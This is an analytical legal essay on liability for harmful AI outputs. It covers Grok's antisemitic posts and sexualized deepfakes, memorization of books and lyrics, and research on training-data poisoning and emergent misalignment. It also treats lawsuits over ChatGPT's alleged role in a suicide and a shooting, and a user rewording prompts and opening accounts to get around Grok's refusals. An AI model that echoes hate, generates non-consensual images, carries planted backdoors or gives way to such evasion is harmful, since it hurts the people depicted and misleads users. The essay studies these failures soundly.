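xAI promised extra checks, a monitoring team working around the clock and publication of Grok's system prompts. Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, was that an update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had brought a set of outdated instructions back into use. They were live for 16 hours. By running the system again without parts of the instructions, xAI's staff singled out three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response." A third told it to reply "just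 like a human" and "keep it engaging." According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its values for the sake of an engaging answer and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

This may not be the whole story. xAI was investigating itself, and it named the lines without saying how often Grok misbehaved with and without each one. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points out that xAI had also updated Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect." The historian Angus Johnston called the company's account "easily falsified," according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. After the incident, xAI kept a similar line but required such claims to be "well substantiated with empirical evidence" (The Decoder,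 *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*).

The lines came from xAI, whether it revived them by accident or chose them deliberately. The users whose extremist posts Grok echoed also contributed, but xAI had instructed the model to match them. Whether xAI acted deliberately affects how much blame it deserves, and perhaps whether a court would award punitive damages.

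### How a general instruction can be responsible for a particular sentence

Nobody at xAI wrote the sentences in which Grok praised Hitler. Many companies would tell a chatbot to keep its replies engaging, and any one sentence it writes also depends on the model's training, the other posts in the thread and random sampling. It would be unfair to hold whoever wrote that instruction responsible for everything that followed.

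This is partly right, since an instruction that makes no difference to the answers does not help cause them. But xAI was able to test for that within four days, and it could have run the same tests before the update. The test cases could have included hostile threads, since a chatbot that replies to the public on X will obviously get hostile posts. xAI needed to foresee that Grok would sometimes repeat the hatred it was replying to, and a line telling it to reflect the tone of each post made that likely.

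The New York Times also tested general instructions by asking Grok the same questions under successive versions of its prompt. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, by July 11 the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Short, general instructions can thus have large effects on some subjects and little on others, so a claimant has to test the prompt on the subject of the harmful answer and can't rely on its general tendency.

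Reading the script is enough to show that its author caused a canned reply, but showing that a general instruction caused an output takes an experiment, which many claimants can't afford. This expense is a reason to require companies to test prompt changes and keep the results, but a poor reason to excuse the author when the evidence exists.

### Asato's claim against xAI

A London court may soon have to decide how much a system prompt matters. Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, criticized Grok in January 2026 after users prompted it to generate sexualized images of women and children. From about January 11, users asked for such images of her. One video, made from a television interview, showed men assaulting her. She sued xAI in June. Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI?* describes her suit as probably the first English claim over non-consensual intimate deepfakes. The company faces other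 suits in the United States over Grok's images.

Asato's claim is for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. UK data protection law puts most duties on the *controller*, the person or company that decides why and how to process personal data. Asato names xAI as controller for how it designed, trained and instructed Grok and for the images it published, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). The data protection claim depends on who made the decisions about using her data, rather than on whose words or pictures the output contains, and a system prompt is written evidence of some of those decisions. Asato wants damages and an order requiring technical measures that stop Grok from generating images of her.

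Asato's lawyers allege that xAI weakened earlier safety filters and that Grok's instructions placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and told the model to "assume good intent." GDN Online reports that the instructions also forbade helping users who were "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity." xAI may rely on that line, but it is a weak safeguard beside an instruction to presume that users mean well. It also left a gap, because users began making the images of Asato before February, when creating an intimate image of someone without consent, not just sharing one, became a crime in England.

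These permissions are more specific than "keep it engaging." Someone who writes that there are no limits on sexual content has considered the subject and can foresee that some users will ask for it with real people's faces. But the permissions may have no effect. If Grok complied just as often with those lines removed, the fault would lie more in its training and filters. Reuters found in early February that Grok still made such images after xAI had tightened its rules, even when users warned that the subjects did not consent, so the prompt may not be the only cause. Blaming the training and filters would hardly help xAI against Asato, because xAI is both developer and deployer. The distinction would matter much more if a separate company had written the prompt.

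The company, now called SpaceXSI, filed its defense at the end of October, arguing that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts," according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). Asato replies that the company rewrote users' requests to add graphic details, and her filing describes elements no user had requested, such as pulling up her clothing. If she proves this, the company's statement could be true only of what users typed, because the image model received prompts the company had changed.

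SpaceXSI also says that it removed the images that broke its terms, including a video in which Asato is chloroformed. It argues that the others can't breach her privacy because reasonable viewers would see them as fictitious. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the English courts accepted that information can be private even if it is false, but that case concerned a book that readers might have believed. The data protection claim depends less on whether anyone was fooled, because Grok used her real face. The court has not yet decided any of these points.

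### Personas written by users

Some services let users write characters and publish them for others to talk to. The author typically supplies a name, a description and a few sample lines, and the company's model generates the replies. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide, involved a character of this kind. Someone who writes a character and talks to it alone is in much the same position as any user writing a prompt, but publishing it makes them something like a small deployer, because their instructions then shape conversations they will never see.

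If a user publishes a "diet buddy" persona whose description tells it to praise fasting and mock anyone who eats dinner, they could foresee that someone with an eating disorder would talk to it, and they share the blame if she starves herself. If the description says only that the character is a cheerful gym coach, and the model tells her to stop eating after a long conversation, the author did not ask for this and probably could not have prevented it. A persona can also harm someone before anyone talks to it, for example if its description presents the author's former partner as a sex worker and gives her real name. The author is then responsible for the description as for any other published text.

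The company has more control than the author in all of these cases. It chooses the model, sets the filters, decides which characters to recommend, and can read conversations that the author can't. Anyone can publish a character without testing it, so the company should expect some to be written recklessly and others to fail in ways their authors didn't foresee. It also knows, or can find out, whether the person talking to the character is a child. Suing the author will often be pointless, because many authors are anonymous or have no money, and some are children.

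## Training data and the sources a system looks up

Unlike someone who writes a persona, most people whose words end up in training data did not mean to influence a chatbot, and many wrote before chatbots existed. Others sold, collected or graded the material knowing what it was for, and a few planted text to make a system misbehave.

### The people behind the data

Authors can foresee little of what a model will do with their words, and they usually can't find out whether a developer has used them. Kochetkov coded forty laws, court rulings and policy documents from 2019 to 2026 and found none that creates a general duty to credit authors when a developer trains on their work. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but authors have no independent way to inspect the data.

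Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google, reportedly for about $60 million a year. It knows that its threads mix expert advice with jokes, and it has the votes and replies that help tell them apart. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of web pages for anyone to use, does not promise that the pages are accurate, and developers who use them know that.

Dataset compilers choose what to include, so they can do some checking. The German nonprofit LAION published a list of more than five billion links to captioned images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained over 3,000 links to suspected child abuse images, and child protection organizations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the list and released a cleaned version in 2024, after comparing the links with those organizations' records of known abuse material, a check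 it could have made before the first release.

Annotators who grade answers under the developer's guidelines can see that an answer is wrong, but not how a grade will affect the model once the developer pools it with thousands of others. If the guidelines reward confident answers, whoever wrote them is at fault. People who plant false or manipulative text are in a very different position, because they intend the effect.

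The developer chooses the data suppliers, and only the developer can test what their combined data does. It also profits from the result, and a claimant can find the developer. These are good reasons to hold the developer responsible for the data in most cases, though they are weaker when someone has deceived it.

### When the output repeats a source

If a passage appears many times in the training data, the model may learn to give each word in it a probability close to 1, so it can reproduce the whole passage. Researchers call this *memorization*.

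Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured memorization of books in Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose parameters Meta has published. They gave it 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, that probability was above one half, which requires the model to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. If it gave each one an even chance, it would produce the exact passage about once in a quadrillion tries. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, the share was 0.13%, probably because far fewer web pages copy or quote it.

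Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) then tested commercial chatbots, whose safeguards might prevent copying. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the same Harry Potter book, even though the researchers did not try to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly 96%, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 also required this and stopped after about 4%. The effort a user needs to get a copy therefore varies a lot between systems, and a German court has treated that effort as relevant to whether the user is to blame.

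In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled mostly in GEMA's favor on November 11, 2025. Its written judgment is *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data. With web search off, GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT questions such as what a song's lyrics, chorus or first verse were. The answers contained recognizable parts of all nine lyrics, mixed in some cases with invented verses.

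OpenAI argued that a user can provoke almost any output. As an example, it had given the chatbot thirteen riddles, including "what is six times six?" and a request for another word for "without breath," and told it to join the answers into a sentence. The chatbot produced two lines from each of two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, because it showed how much steering a user needs to do when the words come from the user, whereas GEMA had supplied only a title in its questions. The court also ruled out chance, given the length and complexity of the lyrics.

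The court held that the lyrics were physically present in the model, even though no one could point to a separate file containing them. It compared this to an MP3, which is a copy of a song although it stores the sound in compressed form. The court then considered who had made the copies that appeared on users' screens, which under German law depends partly on who controls the act. OpenAI had chosen the lyrics as training data, designed and trained the model, and was responsible for the memorization, while the prompts had not dictated any content. A user who merely triggered a copy had not made it, though the court allowed that control could pass to a user who provokes an output.

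OpenAI also compared itself to a search engine or a hosting platform. The court answered that OpenAI was responsible for the content of its own models and had known since at least 2021 that they memorized text. The court also rejected a comparison with online services that record radio broadcasts at a user's request, for which German courts treat the user as the one who makes the copy.

GEMA's lawyers tested GPT-4 with the ordinary chatbot, but they tested GPT-4o with custom versions that used a script written by GEMA, the claimant. The script described the chatbots as experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them completely. It probably made the model more likely to recite the lyrics, though it can't have supplied the words. GEMA could have settled whether it had this effect by repeating the test without the script.

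The songwriters won only in part, because the court dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated their personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The ruling is not final. The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de.

On July 31, 2026, the same court ruled against the music generator Suno, in a decision that is also not final. GEMA's testers supplied much more this time, entering the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "Schlager," and Suno produced music that resembled the original songs (LG München I, 2026). They sent the same prompt 4 to 176 times per song, and GEMA picked the recordings that showed the copying most clearly. The court still held Suno responsible, because the prompts did not specify melody, harmony or rhythm,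 and repeating an unchanged prompt does not steer the result.

That reasoning is sound on where the melody came from, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users get such a result. One striking copy in 176 attempts would suggest far less harm than one in four, and that frequency should matter when a court sets damages.

In both cases the people who wrote the source were the victims. When a chatbot repeats a libel from a web page, the page's author may also be a defendant. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the person who first published a libel can be liable for harm from its repetition if they could reasonably have expected someone to repeat it. A person who writes a page today in the hope that chatbots will pick it up plausibly meets that test, but the writer of a 2009 forum post hardly does.

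### When the system misreads a source

In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, which summarize web pages above the search results, included advice to mix about an eighth of a cup of nontoxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The suggestion matched a joke that a Reddit user had posted eleven years earlier. Another answer included advice to eat at least one small rock a day that came from an article in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

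The glue answer repeated its source quite accurately, but Google's system introduced an error by presenting a joke as advice. Someone reading the original thread could see the other comments and the tone, while the person who asked Google saw only a confident instruction. The commenter could foresee that strangers would read the joke, but had no reason to expect a search company to present it as cooking advice.

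Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote that AI Overviews generally don't make things up, and that their errors tend to come from misread queries, misread language or a lack of good pages. She said almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and the system found one of the few pages that addressed the question, an *Onion* article republished on a geology software company's site. This explains the mistake well but is a poor excuse, because Google chose to answer from one odd page when it could have shown ordinary search results. After the incident, it limited the use of satire and user-written posts in answers that could mislead people, which it could have done earlier.

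The republisher's responsibility is harder to judge. Moving the article away from a site famous for satire removed a clue that both people and software rely on. But the republisher's readers could still see the joke, and it had no duty to write for machines. A court is unlikely to hold it responsible if someone ate a rock.

A claimant has better evidence in a case about a page the system looked up than in one about training data, because a complete log identifies the page. The discussion of Section 230 below covers a Munich court's ruling on Google's liability for AI Overviews.

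### When data changes a model's behavior in general

Training data can do harm even when no passage from it appears in the output. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (Souly and colleagues, 2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the data to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the input. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on over twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

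If a roughly constant number of documents is enough to poison a model of any size, one person could poison a large one. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, so that only someone with enormous resources could attack a large model. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose a harmless behavior, and they did not show that so few documents could teach a model something more complicated, or that the result holds for the much larger models companies now sell.

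Whoever plants the documents in such an attack is plainly to blame, but will usually be anonymous. Whether the developer shares the blame depends on what it could have done. No staff could read trillions of words to find 250 documents. But since October 2025, a developer can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable, and it can record where its data came from, screen for unusual clusters of pages and test the finished model for odd reactions. A developer that skipped precautions a careful company would take would be negligent, even though those precautions might have missed this particular attack.

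*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) suggests dividing liability by the source of the data problem. The developer would be liable for gaps and outdated data. If someone manipulates the data, the deployer would be liable when the system rarely changes, as when a fake plate fools a parking garage's license plate reader. Developer and deployer would be jointly liable when the system keeps taking in new data, as a chatbot does. Joint liability makes sense for web pages that a chatbot looks up, since the deployer often decides where it may search. It is less convincing for documents planted in the training data, which the deployer has never seen and can't remove.

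Their approach assumes that someone can identify the bad data. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be difficult even for experts. The researchers trained GPT-4o further (*fine-tuned* it) on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for computer code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about violence, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were disturbing, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. On a wider set that the researchers had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

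They also fine-tuned copies of the model on secure code, and these did not misbehave. Neither did a model trained on the same flawed code in conversations where the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The harm therefore depended on the context in which the code appeared, and someone who inspected only the code could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers about the findings, and those researchers found them very surprising. A company that had caused this by accident in 2024 would have had a good argument that the harm was unforeseeable. That argument is much weaker now, because any company that fine-tunes a model can ask it a few hundred unrelated questions before release. The problem may also be easy to fix. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that further training on a few hundred harmless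 examples largely restored a model's normal behavior. The deployer often does the fine-tuning, and in those cases it takes on the responsibility for data that usually falls on the developer.

### The mushroom book

Courts were deciding who is responsible for false information long before chatbots. The best-known American case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1991. Two people bought *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and relied on it to pick wild mushrooms in 1988. They became critically ill after eating them and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had bought copies from a British publisher and sold them in the United States, but had neither written nor edited the book.

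The plaintiffs argued that the mushroom book was a defective product, so Putnam should pay without proof of carelessness. The court said that product liability covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas, because people would be slower to share ideas if they could be strictly liable for any error in them. The plaintiffs cited earlier rulings that treated aeronautical charts as products. The court answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom book was like a book on how to use a compass.

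The negligence claim also failed. The court held that a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of what it publishes, although it may choose to take one on. A publisher that had to check everything would print fewer books, and the court noted that free speech also weighed against such a duty.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021 in a case about an Austrian newspaper. Its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes, and a reader had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

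*Winter* strongly protects platforms, libraries and compilers that pass on other people's text without vouching for it. It protects authors less clearly, because the court discussed the duty of the mushroom book's publisher, not its authors. US law can make someone liable for carelessly giving false information that leads to physical injury, but courts have been reluctant to apply this to writers who address the general public. Someone who sells a company a table of drug doses for its medical chatbot is more exposed to liability, because they know who will rely on the table and for what.

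*Winter* is less helpful to developers because Putnam sold the words it had received, while a developer turns its sources into a system that writes new sentences. That is closer to what the chart maker did in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985). A cargo plane had crashed into a mountain in Alaska, and the chart on board followed a faulty landing procedure issued by the US government. The chart maker said it had only republished the government's information, but the court held it strictly liable because it had converted the text into a graphic product of its own. A developer who blames a faulty source would face the same objection if a court accepts that a chatbot is a technical tool.

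### Is a dataset a product component?

A claimant could also try to sue the dataset's supplier as the maker of a defective part. In US law, a component supplier is generally liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the finished product and this made the product defective. A company that sells sound bolts is not liable merely because a customer used them in a badly designed ladder.

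There is a reasonable case for treating some datasets as product components. Companies sell them in numbered versions for a stated purpose, and developers build them into products. A dataset full of planted documents resembles a contaminated ingredient, which is defective regardless of how the cook uses it.

The main objection is that a dataset is information, and *Winter* keeps information outside product liability. Suppliers can also argue that none of the dataset stays in the finished model, so the dataset is less like a part than like a textbook a student has read. The Munich court's finding that the lyrics were physically present in the model weakens that argument, at least for memorized text, although the court was interpreting copyright law. The finding on flawed code supports the suppliers, because the same material can be harmless in one context and harmful in another, and the developer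 chooses the context. The EU's new product liability rules, covered below, extend to intangible components but not to information as such.

I expect courts to treat a specialized dataset as a component sooner than they would treat a copy of the public web as one. If a vendor promises verified medical answers and delivers invented ones, the dataset is defective before the developer uses it. A raw web crawl is expected to contain errors, so it is hard to say what would make it defective.

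### Should data suppliers pay?

Making suppliers pay for harm would give them a reason to check and label their material. Compilers often know things about a collection that a developer would struggle to discover, and LAION could have known about the abuse images. Liability would also give victims someone to sue when a model has no solvent company behind it.

Holding ordinary authors liable would do more harm than good. If 10,000 pages contributed equally to an answer that caused $1 million in damage, each author would owe $100, far less than the cost of finding and suing them. Current tools also could not reliably identify the pages. Authors who feared such claims might stop writing about medicine, chemistry or mushrooms, which would remove warnings as well as errors.

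Many authors also never agreed to supply their work for training. According to the Munich court, Suno got its recordings by circumventing the technical protection that YouTube uses to stop downloads. A developer who takes a work that way should not be able to ask its author to share the cost of any harm the output causes.

Liability makes sense for suppliers who knew what the data was for and could have prevented the harm. Someone who plants text to corrupt a system easily meets that test, as does a vendor who sells a dataset as checked when it is not. A volunteer who compiles a free collection should perhaps be liable only for dangers they knew about or ignored after a warning, because a stricter rule would leave collections to companies large enough to insure themselves.

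When a developer buys training data, a contract can spare the victim from having to trace the data. The developer pays the victim, then recovers the money from the vendor if the vendor broke a promise about quality. Kretschmer and colleagues would bar developers from using contracts to pass their duty to correct unlawful outputs down to deployers or users. Free collections usually come with no promises, so a developer who uses one has nobody to recover from and more reason to inspect it before training.

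## The user who wrote the prompt

Companies facing a claim often blame the prompt, since there would be no answer without one. But the user may have asked an innocent question, followed a dangerous answer, set out to hurt someone else, or repeated a false answer without checking it. Courts handle all these cases mainly with rules much older than AI.

Under the product liability rule of *foreseeable misuse*, a manufacturer has to plan for the ways people predictably misuse a product, such as standing on a chair. In California, misuse is a complete defense only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. An *intervening cause* is an event between the defendant's act and the harm, often something another person does. If it was unexpected enough, it ends the defendant's liability, and lawyers call it a superseding cause. Even a crime does not end liability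 if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the master keys in the lobby can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. *Comparative fault* reduces a victim's award in proportion to the victim's own blame, and in many US states a victim who bears more than half the blame gets nothing.

A user who asks an innocent question is unlikely to be liable under these rules. Suppose a user asks who owns a local restaurant, and the chatbot falsely describes the owner as a convicted thief. The question is a but-for cause of the accusation, but asking it was not careless. It is also not a superseding cause, because companies build chatbots to answer such questions. The case is different if the user asked for a story in which the owner steals. The Munich court relied on a similar distinction when it held that asking for a song's lyrics does not make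 the user responsible for the copy. Google has also blamed the prompting in a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, which the next section covers.

### Users who come to harm themselves

The man who ate bromide came up with the plan himself and did not check the chemical before eating it, so a jury might reduce his award. The jury would have less reason to call his question misuse, since people predictably ask chatbots about their diets. Disputes over the user's responsibility are much more bitter when the user was a child.

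Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, took his own life in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which he had first used for homework. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported their allegations that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times. The parents called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices."

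In November 2025 OpenAI blamed Adam's suicide on his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (Lawler, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*). The company cited terms that require teenagers to have a parent's consent. It also cited a usage policy that prohibits using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm (PC Gamer, *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

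"Unforeseeable" is the weakest word on OpenAI's list. The company had written a rule against this use and, if the parents are right, had software counting the mentions. It could hardly have done either without foreseeing the danger. It also could not have been surprised that a high school student was using ChatGPT, whatever its terms required.

OpenAI's argument about causation deserves more weight. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. A jury could conclude that he would have died anyway. But the same facts help his parents, because harm is easier to foresee when a user describes his own risk so clearly. If ChatGPT could recognize when to recommend help 100 times, OpenAI could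 perhaps have designed it to end the conversation or alert a person. California law also requires only that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, not the sole cause.

US courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions. One covers defendants who had a duty to protect the person, as a psychiatric hospital does for its patients. OpenAI can point to *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man did not have a therapist's duty to prevent his death. The Raines will therefore have a stronger case if they can prove that ChatGPT encouraged Adam, not only that it failed to stop him.

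Comparative fault is unlikely to help OpenAI much. Courts judge a teenager's carelessness by what is reasonable to expect of someone that age. If OpenAI had a duty to protect Adam from harming himself, reducing the award because he did so would also be odd. The coordinated ChatGPT cases, covered below under defective products, raise many of the same questions.

### Users who attack someone else

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University (FSU). State authorities later disclosed that ChatGPT had answered his practical questions about the attack, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, sued in August, as Cross (2026) reported in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*.

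Chabba's family argues that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged and produce polished answers rather than refuse, so that its replies to the gunman were a "foreseeable result," as News From The States quotes the complaint. The family also argues that OpenAI missed the warning signs. According to CyberScoop, the family alleges that ChatGPT could recall earlier conversations, and that the hundreds of chats, taken together, showed the gunman might be planning to harm people at the university.

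OpenAI answers the first argument by saying that ChatGPT gave factual information anyone could find in public sources. This matters for but-for causation, since the user might have found the same facts with a search engine. But it is less persuasive as a moral excuse, for the reason Thompson gave about officials who say someone else would have done it. The crime is also a doubtful superseding cause, because developers expect some users to ask for help with violence and train their models to refuse.

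OpenAI answers the second argument by saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). US law generally does not require people to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. A chatbot company may hold a more complete record of what someone has said than any therapist does, although it isn't a therapist.

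A duty to warn would also be hard to carry out. At ChatGPT's volume, software that wrongly flagged only one message in 100,000 would produce about 200,000 false alarms a week. A company that reported them all would send police to the homes of many harmless users, such as novelists and worried parents. A narrower duty, covering only users the company's staff had already identified as dangerous, would be much easier to defend. But it might tempt companies to look less closely, so it would also need to cover warning signs that a careful company would have investigated.

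In October 2026 Joshi told the court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. What OpenAI knew will also matter in the California lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight victims and injured 27 people. In December a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep ChatGPT conversations linked to that shooting confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

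A user can be both wrongdoer and victim. *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed* (Kang, 2026) describes a case in which a man killed his mother and then himself, and both estates sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. His conduct could greatly reduce what his own estate recovers. His mother did nothing wrong, so her estate's recovery shouldn't be reduced for comparative fault, though OpenAI could still argue that her son should bear most of the responsibility.

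### Who made the Grok images?

In December 2025 xAI let every user of X have Grok alter a photograph that someone else had posted and publish the result. Rios's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which she filed in California in January for an anonymous woman and others like her, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. It cites two estimates of how many were sexualized. The New York Times conservatively estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate that about 3 million were sexualized images of men, women or children, including around 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The totals differ partly because the first covers only images of women. Many sexualized images would not be illegal. Even by the lower estimate, making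 them was far more common than it would be if only a few people had got around a filter.

The woman in the lawsuit had posted a fully clothed picture of herself. The next day she found that Grok had published a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She reported it several times a day, and X took it down on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. Her lawyers argue that xAI both made and published the image, and that users were behaving in "reasonably foreseeable ways." They say other companies take precautions such as removing sexual images from the training data, hiring outsiders to attack the safeguards before release, blocking suspicious prompts, and checking each finished picture before anyone sees it. They claim that several of these would each have prevented the images.

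That last claim is probably too strong, since no filter catches everything, but they only need to show that a reasonable precaution would probably have stopped the images that harmed their clients. Plain requests should be the easiest to catch. xAI's response in January also weakens its case. It limited image generation on X to paying subscribers on January 8, but researchers estimated that Grok was still producing 1,500 such images an hour the next day, when xAI could no longer say that the misuse was unexpected.

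KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that four people are now suing in that case. One of them, who may never have used X, alleges that her father used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a minor. Teenagers have brought a similar suit against xAI. On September 28, 2026, a judge refused to pause the class action or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*), without deciding who made the images.

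In August 2026 xAI sought to hold a user responsible for Grok's output by suing Terry Harwood of South Carolina, apparently the first time an AI company had sued a user over what its own system produced. According to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities and used misleading prompts to turn ordinary photographs into sexual images without the subjects' consent. The company says that Grok refused and that Harwood kept altering the requests to get around its safeguards. Harwood, who faces separate criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors, has not publicly responded to the suit. xAI also says it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and made more than 73,000 reports to the US center that collects reports of child exploitation, leading to nearly 250 arrests in 2026.

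Both sides could be right about the users they describe. Someone who lies about his identity and keeps working around refusals is much more to blame than someone who types one request and gets a picture, and he has a weaker claim that the company led him on. xAI's enforcement figures don't show how often its safeguards failed, because a large number of reports could mean an effective filter, an enormous number of attempts, or both.

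A company can also foresee that users will keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt has the same chance of getting through, a user who tries 69 times has an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real users learn from refusals, so their odds would probably be better. If the company locked an account after five refusals, the chance would fall to about 5%, unless the user opened new accounts, as xAI says Harwood did. If xAI can prove that it had such limits and that Harwood used false names to evade them, it has a good argument that he was the main cause, but the argument is much weaker if it let him keep trying.

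The person in the photograph is not at fault in either version. A court can hold both the user and the company liable to her, so proving that Harwood acted deliberately would not clear xAI. His conduct affects how he and xAI should divide the damages.

### Rules that put the duty on the provider

Minnesota avoids much of this dispute. In May 2026 its legislature voted 197 to 1 for a civil law against "nudification," the use of AI to turn a picture of a person into a nude or sexual one. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, describes it as banning products such as Grok's image generator from producing these images. A rule aimed at the product doesn't require anyone to find the user, prove what he wanted, or decide whether he was unusually determined. The EU has since agreed to ban intimate deepfakes made without consent.

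xAI sued Minnesota on July 27, days before the law took effect on August 1. A federal court refused to block it on July 31 and again on September 4, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The judge found that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State." The judge also reasoned that xAI would have sued sooner than three months after the law passed if it had really feared irreparable harm. These are reasons to leave the law in force during the lawsuit. They don't settle whether it is constitutional.

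Mike Masnick thinks it is quite reasonable to dislike these apps, but he argued in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) that the law fails the narrow tailoring test US courts often apply to laws restricting speech. The objection is serious because a rule that ignores the user's purpose can also catch people with legitimate ones, and a provider that faces penalties for any mistake will refuse many lawful requests. This loss of lawful use seems acceptable for realistic sexual images of identifiable people, because few users have a good reason to make them without consent. The loss would be much greater if legislators applied the same approach to chemistry questions.

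Criminal law usually requires more proof of what the provider knew. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), two German prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analyzed scenarios in which a user generates child sexual abuse images, then resolved their differences. They concluded that the user who deliberately requests the images is the main offender. The person legally responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the crime, but the company can't be, because German criminal law applies only to individuals.

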